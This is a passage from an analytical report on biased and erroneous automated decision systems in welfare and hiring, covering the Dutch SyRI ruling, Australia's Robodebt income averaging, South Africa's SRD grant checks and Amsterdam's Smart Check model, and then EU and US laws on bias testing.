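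Six organisations and two well-known writers took the state to court. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation was unlawful, and it summarised the judgment in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The convention requires a government to show that any interference with private life is necessary and proportionate. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose, but ruled that SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify such a large intrusion.

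The court also warned that SyRI might link fraud to low social status or an immigrant background, and noted that the authorities had used it only in poor neighbourhoods. But it did not find that any group had been falsely accused more often than another. It had no data to determine this, because the state had not disclosed the models even to the judges.

The claimants had made privacy the centre of their case, so the government had to justify its interference with privacy, which it could not do while hiding how the system worked. The same secrecy would have hurt the claimants in a discrimination claim, because they would first have needed some evidence of unequal treatment. The ruling is therefore strong authority against secret profiling of this kind, but weak evidence that SyRI discriminated.

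The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. It may have lost little by stopping, since the system seems never to have found much fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the judgment has few direct legal consequences for other systems, some of which might survive a challenge if the state were more open about them. Rotterdam, for example, kept using its own fraud model until 2021.

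### Averaged income in Australia

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover alleged overpayments of benefits. The benefits agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

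Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. Ellen earns $26,000 between July and December, loses her job and claims the benefit from January to June. She earns nothing in that period and reports this correctly.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | None claimed | $500 |
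| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | – | $450 |

Ellen appears to owe $5,850 over the 13 fortnights of her claim, although she received exactly what she was entitled to, because averaging assigns half of her wages to months when she earned nothing.

People who claimed all year could have the same problem if their work was irregular. If Frank earns $2,000 every other fortnight and nothing in between, he should receive $500 in each fortnight without earnings, or $250 a fortnight on average. Averaging gives him earnings of $1,000 and a benefit of $50 every fortnight, so he appears to owe $200 a fortnight, or $5,200 over the year. Averaging causes no error for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The method was therefore least reliable for casual and seasonal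 workers, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of the year.

Until Robodebt, staff often asked employers for payroll records before claiming a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to find payslips or bank statements themselves, sometimes from several years earlier. If they did not, the debt calculated from their averaged income stood, and private collectors could pursue them for it.

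The Australian government stopped using income averaging as sole proof of a debt in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It refunded this money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a settlement that the court approved in 2021.

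A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law, and that officials had gone ahead without one. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. A statistical audit could have detected the averaging error, but not this suffering or what officials knew.

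Lawyers for the victims used the commission's evidence to reopen the earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

### Automated vetting in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves during the COVID-19 pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to people whose income is no more than R624. Applications must be made online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants' names against government databases and asks their banks how much money they have received.

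In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found much of this process unconstitutional in a case brought by a research institute and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants. In the judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) identified errors in both checks. Databases could list people as employed, studying or receiving other support long after this had stopped being true. The bank check counted deposits regardless of their purpose.

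Suppose Lindiwe has no income, and her brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The check of her bank account shows that she received more than R624, so SASSA refuses her grant that month, although none of the money was for her own living costs. The applicants also complained that the check counted money twice when one member of a household passed it to another. Twala ruled that income should mean money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that occasional gifts should not disqualify anyone.

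An applicant who lost a grant in this way could appeal, but only online and only on the evidence already in the application, so Lindiwe could not have submitted a note from her brother. By the time of the hearing, the government had accepted that the appeal process was too narrow.

The number of people wrongly excluded is uncertain. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold but budgeted for at most 10.5 million. A 2021 analysis cited by the applicants estimated that the databases wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35%. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants put the database error rate at 33% at the appeal hearing.

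The Wits University opinion article *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, blames the digital application process for a fall in recipients from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. But the court's figures show that applications also fell when stricter rules took effect. Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million and applications from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, while the approval rate was 69% in both months. The immediate fall therefore came from fewer people applying, not from the software rejecting a larger share of them. Online-only applications may have kept some people away, but the government had also lowered the income threshold to R350, which it later raised to R624.

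Besides finding mistakes, Twala concluded that the government had used the database and bank checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, which the government denied. He struck down the rules that authorised the checks and ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices and new evidence in appeals. He also ordered it to plan increases in the grant and the income threshold.

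In March 2025, the High Court granted the Treasury and SASSA leave to appeal the ruling on the SRD grant (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the government's lawyer said replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", because the system holds records of about 15 million people. The Treasury warned that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year. The lawyer acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal. One judge asked why people who could not afford a phone should have to apply electronically.

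The scale the government cites is a good reason to automate most decisions, but it does not justify refusing help at an office or ignoring evidence that a deposit was not income. The cost estimate also depends largely on how much the grant and threshold would rise, which has little to do with whether the checks are accurate. The appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

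### When claimants have to prove the computer wrong

An agency that accuses someone of fraud or demands repayment should ordinarily have evidence that the person was overpaid. In these cases, agencies treated a mismatch or a gap in the paperwork as that evidence and left claimants to prove that they had not been overpaid.

| Case | What the agency treated as sufficient | What the claimant had to do |
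|---|---|---|
| Indiana | A missing document or appointment | Find the mistake and reapply or appeal |
| Michigan | A mismatch in earnings and no reply | Notice an online message and answer within ten days |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Any unproved part of the parent's share | Produce a complete record of payments |
| Robodebt | Average income above reported income | Produce old payslips or bank statements |
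| South African grant | A database entry or a bank deposit | Appeal online without new evidence |

This shift also hides the error rate from the agency. Suppose it sends 1,000 debt notices, and 700 recipients owe nothing. If 40% of those 700 can find their old payslips and reply, the agency will cancel 280 debts and leave 420 false ones in place. An official who counted only successful challenges would put the error rate at 28% instead of 70%. People who are ill, have moved or cannot read the letter easily are the least able to reply, so they would be over-represented among the remaining 420.

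Appeal statistics can mislead for the same reason. The South African applicants reported that 99% of appeals failed. A high failure rate might mean the original decisions were correct, but it is a poor measure of their accuracy if the people hearing appeals cannot consider new evidence. Checking a random sample of rejected claims, with staff collecting the missing information, would be a better test.

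### Discrimination by group and harm to poor people

Omega Young's case would count as a single false rejection in a table of error rates, so testimony is needed to show how a wrong decision can harm someone. But the people who testify may have suffered more than most, and cases chosen for their severity cannot be used to estimate how often such systems fail.

Interviews, inquiries and court cases are weak evidence about differences between groups, because investigators seldom asked for error rates by race, sex or disability. The Dutch childcare benefit case has the clearest finding of discrimination, since the tax office used nationality as an input and the minister admitted it. Amnesty International also reported that the false accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities. In the SyRI case, the court identified only a risk of discrimination.

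The South African judge found a breach of the right to equality because applicants for other grants could get help in person, while applicants for this grant could not. He accepted that the online process disadvantaged poor and rural people without smartphones, but he had no figures comparing rejection rates by race or sex.

The evidence from Indiana, Michigan and Australia shows harm to claimants in general. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes Robodebt as issuing false debts indiscriminately to already disadvantaged people. That is a serious harm to a vulnerable group, but it does not establish that the scheme treated some claimants worse than others because of their race or sex.

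A rule that is wrong equally often for every group of claimants can still harm a larger share of one group in the wider population. If 20% of one group and 5% of another claim a benefit, and the agency wrongly penalises 10% of claimants in each, it will harm 2% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. Comparing only claimants would show no gap. An inquiry with access to the agency's files could calculate both figures if the agency had recorded which group each claimant belonged to.

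## Attempts to remove bias, and the laws that require them

Organisations have tried to correct biased systems by changing what the systems predict, what data they learn from and how officials use the results. The best-documented attempt was in Amsterdam, where the city tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. The city seemed to have removed the model's bias, but bias then returned in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the model in 2023. Laws in Europe and the United States increasingly address such bias, but they have led to few published tests so far.

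### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators while finding a larger share of applications with errors. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

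Amsterdam officials knew about the childcare-benefit scandal and wanted to avoid another. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city complied immediately. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* then spent eight months testing the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. The reporters had to place some trust in the city, which could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results. But the totals largely matched its internal reports, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

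Smart Check scored each application using 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model had the same selective-label problem as Rotterdam's. The label recorded whether staff had considered a case worth investigating, which the city admitted was a subjective judgement.

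### One model, four measures

The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
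| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the last, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes.

Amsterdam chose the second measure, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. But two groups can have equal shares even when innocent people in one are much more likely to be investigated. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000, so that both have a false positive share of 10%. If 800 people in the first group and 400 in the second have done nothing that deserves investigation, the false positive rates are 12.5% and 25%, and an innocent person in the second group is twice as likely to face an investigation.

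Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review story.

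The city applied the same test to its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the developers gave more weight in training to the records of Western applicants whom staff had considered worth investigating and of non-Western applicants whom staff had not. They gave less weight to the records of the other two groups.

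In a standard version of this method, the weight for each category is the share of records it would contain if nationality and the label were unrelated, divided by the share it actually contains. The table shows the weights for an invented set of 200 records, half from each group. Western applicants worth investigating make up 20% of the records but would make up 25% if the label were unrelated to nationality, so each gets a weight of 25/20, or 1.25.

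| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 people × 1.25 = 50 | 60 people × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 people × 0.83 = 50 | 40 people × 1.25 = 50 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so characteristics that merely stand in for nationality become less useful for the model's predictions. This helps if staff had been too suspicious of migrants, but it teaches the model something false if the two groups really did differ. Amsterdam could not tell which was true because it had no labels from randomly chosen applications.

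In the city's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was a mistake.

Full equality between groups on every measure is usually impossible, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. A trade-off was still likely here, because reweighting gives the model no new information about anyone.

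### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

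The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications.

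One likely reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, 7% of new applications are, and the cases are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 adjusts them for new applications and gives a true chance of about 9%. The score would have to reach about 0.93 before a new application was more likely than not to be worth investigating.

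A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias, whose cause is less clear. Chance may have played a part, and the 22% difference between women and men does not by itself show how firm the finding was. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, which also differ by 22%, it would arise by chance only about one time in 200.

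The checks may also have been biased, because a flag counted as wrong when an investigator saw no reason to pursue the case. If investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, fewer flags on migrants would count as wrong. This could make both the caseworkers and the model look biased against Dutch applicants.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" show that the model did not discriminate. The team wanted about another year to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

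### Whether the purpose was wrong

In March 2022, before the pilot's outcome was known, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, had told the city to stop the project. It objected to inputs such as age, the lack of democratic control, and the amount of personal data used. It also argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and some other inputs but continued the project.

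Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, also thought the problem had no technical fix. A model that treated migrants fairly on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts, and that unfairness would be hard to detect. He asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

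Passing a bias test would not resolve the council's objection, because a model that made equally few mistakes in every group would still process everyone's data to find a small number of offenders. Under De Zwart's alternative, anyone the model wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

Others thought stopping avoided the real issue. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process it knew was biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but repeatedly postponed it, according to the Pulitzer Center.

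Human decisions on welfare vary elsewhere in the Netherlands too. In 2025 the labour inspectorate, the Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, interviewed 18 caseworkers in nine municipalities and discussed invented cases with them. The caseworkers differed, even within the same municipality, in how far they took an applicant's circumstances into account. The inspectorate warned that this could lead to unequal treatment, but it did not measure whether any group fared worse.

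Berkers and Chen are right that withdrawing a model does not make caseworkers fair. But the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer Smart Check. According to the reporters' figures, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding errors and had developed the same bias they had against women and Dutch citizens. The city could still use what it learned by regularly measuring caseworkers' mistakes the way it measured the model's.

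### How the remedies compare

The table sets Amsterdam's experience beside the corrections other organisations and researchers have tried.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the label | Cut the measured bias of the hospital score by 84% | Needs a better outcome to predict |
| Removing inputs | Smart Check still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants | Other inputs carry the same information |
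| Reweighting data | Worked in Amsterdam's tests but not in its pilot | Can widen gaps on other measures or between other groups |
| Separate thresholds | Can equalise error rates by design | Treats people with the same risk differently |
| Human review | Allegheny's screeners often noticed wrong scores, but the hospital's doctors corrected little | Rarely helps people the system overlooked |
| Withdrawal | Ended Smart Check's errors | Brings back the earlier process, which may be biased too |

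There is stronger evidence for changing the label than for other fixes, though researchers have measured its effect only on past records. It suits systems that predict the wrong thing. Amsterdam's label was flawed in a different way, and replacing it would have required checking randomly chosen applications. If 7% of applications deserve investigation, the city would have to check about 24,000 at random to find 1,700 such cases, roughly as many as it had in its training data. At the pilot's rate of 1,600 applications in a few months, that would take years. A smaller random sample would have been enough to test the model, though not to train it.

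Removing inputs has the weakest record of the methods for reducing bias. It is a necessary first step when a model discriminates directly, as the Dutch tax office's did by nationality, but it can make the remaining bias harder to see. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore recommended that the developers of the Latin American child-risk model, who had excluded Indigenous status, record it but use it only to evaluate the model.

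Using separate thresholds for different groups gives an agency the most direct control over error rates, but medical examples show that it can harm the people it is meant to help. It may also be illegal. Since 1991, American law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race or sex.

Human review works best when the reviewer has information the model lacks and enough time to use it. Even then, it safeguards individual cases and does not replace measuring the system's errors.

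### The European Union's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits and services, and that employers use to select staff. Developers must manage risks, document how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Public bodies that use such a system must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

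The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups, so a developer in Amsterdam's position would still have to choose between measures. It also does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover an income-averaging formula like the one behind Robodebt, however much harm the formula did.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to a delay, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits and employment. The stated reasons were that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise compliance were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number of countries had told the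 European Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly. An agency that introduced a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

Agencies often cannot test for ethnic bias because they do not hold data on ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive. The Act had allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. In a change that already applies, the 2026 regulation extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as artificial records, would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards.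 EU data-protection bodies had asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the regulation, the extended permission does not oblige anyone to test for bias.

Dutch experience suggests that many agencies will not test thoroughly for bias until they have to. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties), summarises a small study of public agencies that use software to select cases for checking. The agencies had taken first steps towards testing for bias but did not yet do so routinely. They also did not tell people, when announcing a decision, that software had helped select their case. *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, found that municipalities' impact assessments were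 sometimes missing or too limited.

Completing the assessments also doesn't guarantee that a system is fair. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data-protection assessment and a human-rights assessment. It also states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but the live pilot gave the city reason to doubt that.

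### The federal retreat in the United States

American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991. A worker must show that a practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm.

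In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest possible priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money, which can include state agencies and hospitals.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers and tenants can still bring disparate-impact cases under employment and housing law. The change matters more for public services. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals could not sue under the rules for organisations receiving federal money, so only the government could enforce them.

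In 2024 the federal health department prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include algorithms for allocating care. From 1 May 2025, health-care providers that receive federal money had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

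This duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, which are a poor guide to racial bias. The cost-based hospital score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to include it in the search, but its inputs would not have revealed its effect on Black patients.

State laws differ mainly in whether they require intent. The position at the end of 2025 was as follows:

| State | Rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|
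| California | Applies existing employment-discrimination law to automated systems, and makes testing for bias relevant to an employer's defence | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois | Prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating | 1 January 2026 |
| Texas | Prohibits AI intended to discriminate unlawfully, and states that disparate impact alone does not prove intent | 1 January 2026 |
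| Colorado | Requires reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those on health care and government services | Postponed from 1 February to 30 June 2026 |

Colorado's law was the broadest of these and the closest to the European approach. In a December 2025 order, the president criticised it by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

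### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced a law on hiring software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish each group's selection rate and disparate impact ratio, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not set a minimum ratio, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability.

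Wright and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Galdón-Clavell, found audit reports from only 5% of covered employers. The others were not necessarily all breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

Of the audits that employers published, 96% showed passing ratios. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, since employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them fail. If 24 of the 60 employers that passed and one of the 40 that failed publish their results, 96% of the published audits will show a pass.

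Enforcement has not closed this gap. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Even full compliance would leave much untested. Galdón-Clavell points out that the law covers the tool and not the whole hiring process around it.

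### Liability without intent

The argument for holding organisations liable for unjustified disparities is that algorithms often produce them without anyone intending to. Neither the hospital score nor the tax agency's selection system used race. A law that required proof of intent would probably have missed both. It could also discourage organisations from testing, since it is hard to accuse an employer of intending a disparity it never measured.

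Opponents reply that unequal outcomes can have causes other than discrimination, including real differences in base rates. According to the 2025 presidential order, disparate-impact liability all but forces employers to discriminate by considering race and balancing their workforces to avoid lawsuits. The lung-cancer example, in which equal screening rates would have harmed some patients, gives the opponents' argument some support, as does the unreliability of fixed cut-offs for small groups.

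American law has not treated every disparity as illegal, though these would be good objections if it had. An organisation can defend a practice that serves a legitimate need, and much then depends on whether a less harmful alternative exists. The hospital researchers found one when they trained a model to predict illness instead of cost. The case for liability is strong when an organisation knows of such an alternative and refuses to use it.

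The case for requiring bias tests by law is weaker when every available option harms someone. Amsterdam could choose among a model that more often wrongly flagged migrants, a corrected model that more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens, and caseworkers with much the same bias as the corrected model. A court could require the city to test all three and justify its choice, but it could not determine from the test results alone which one was lawful.
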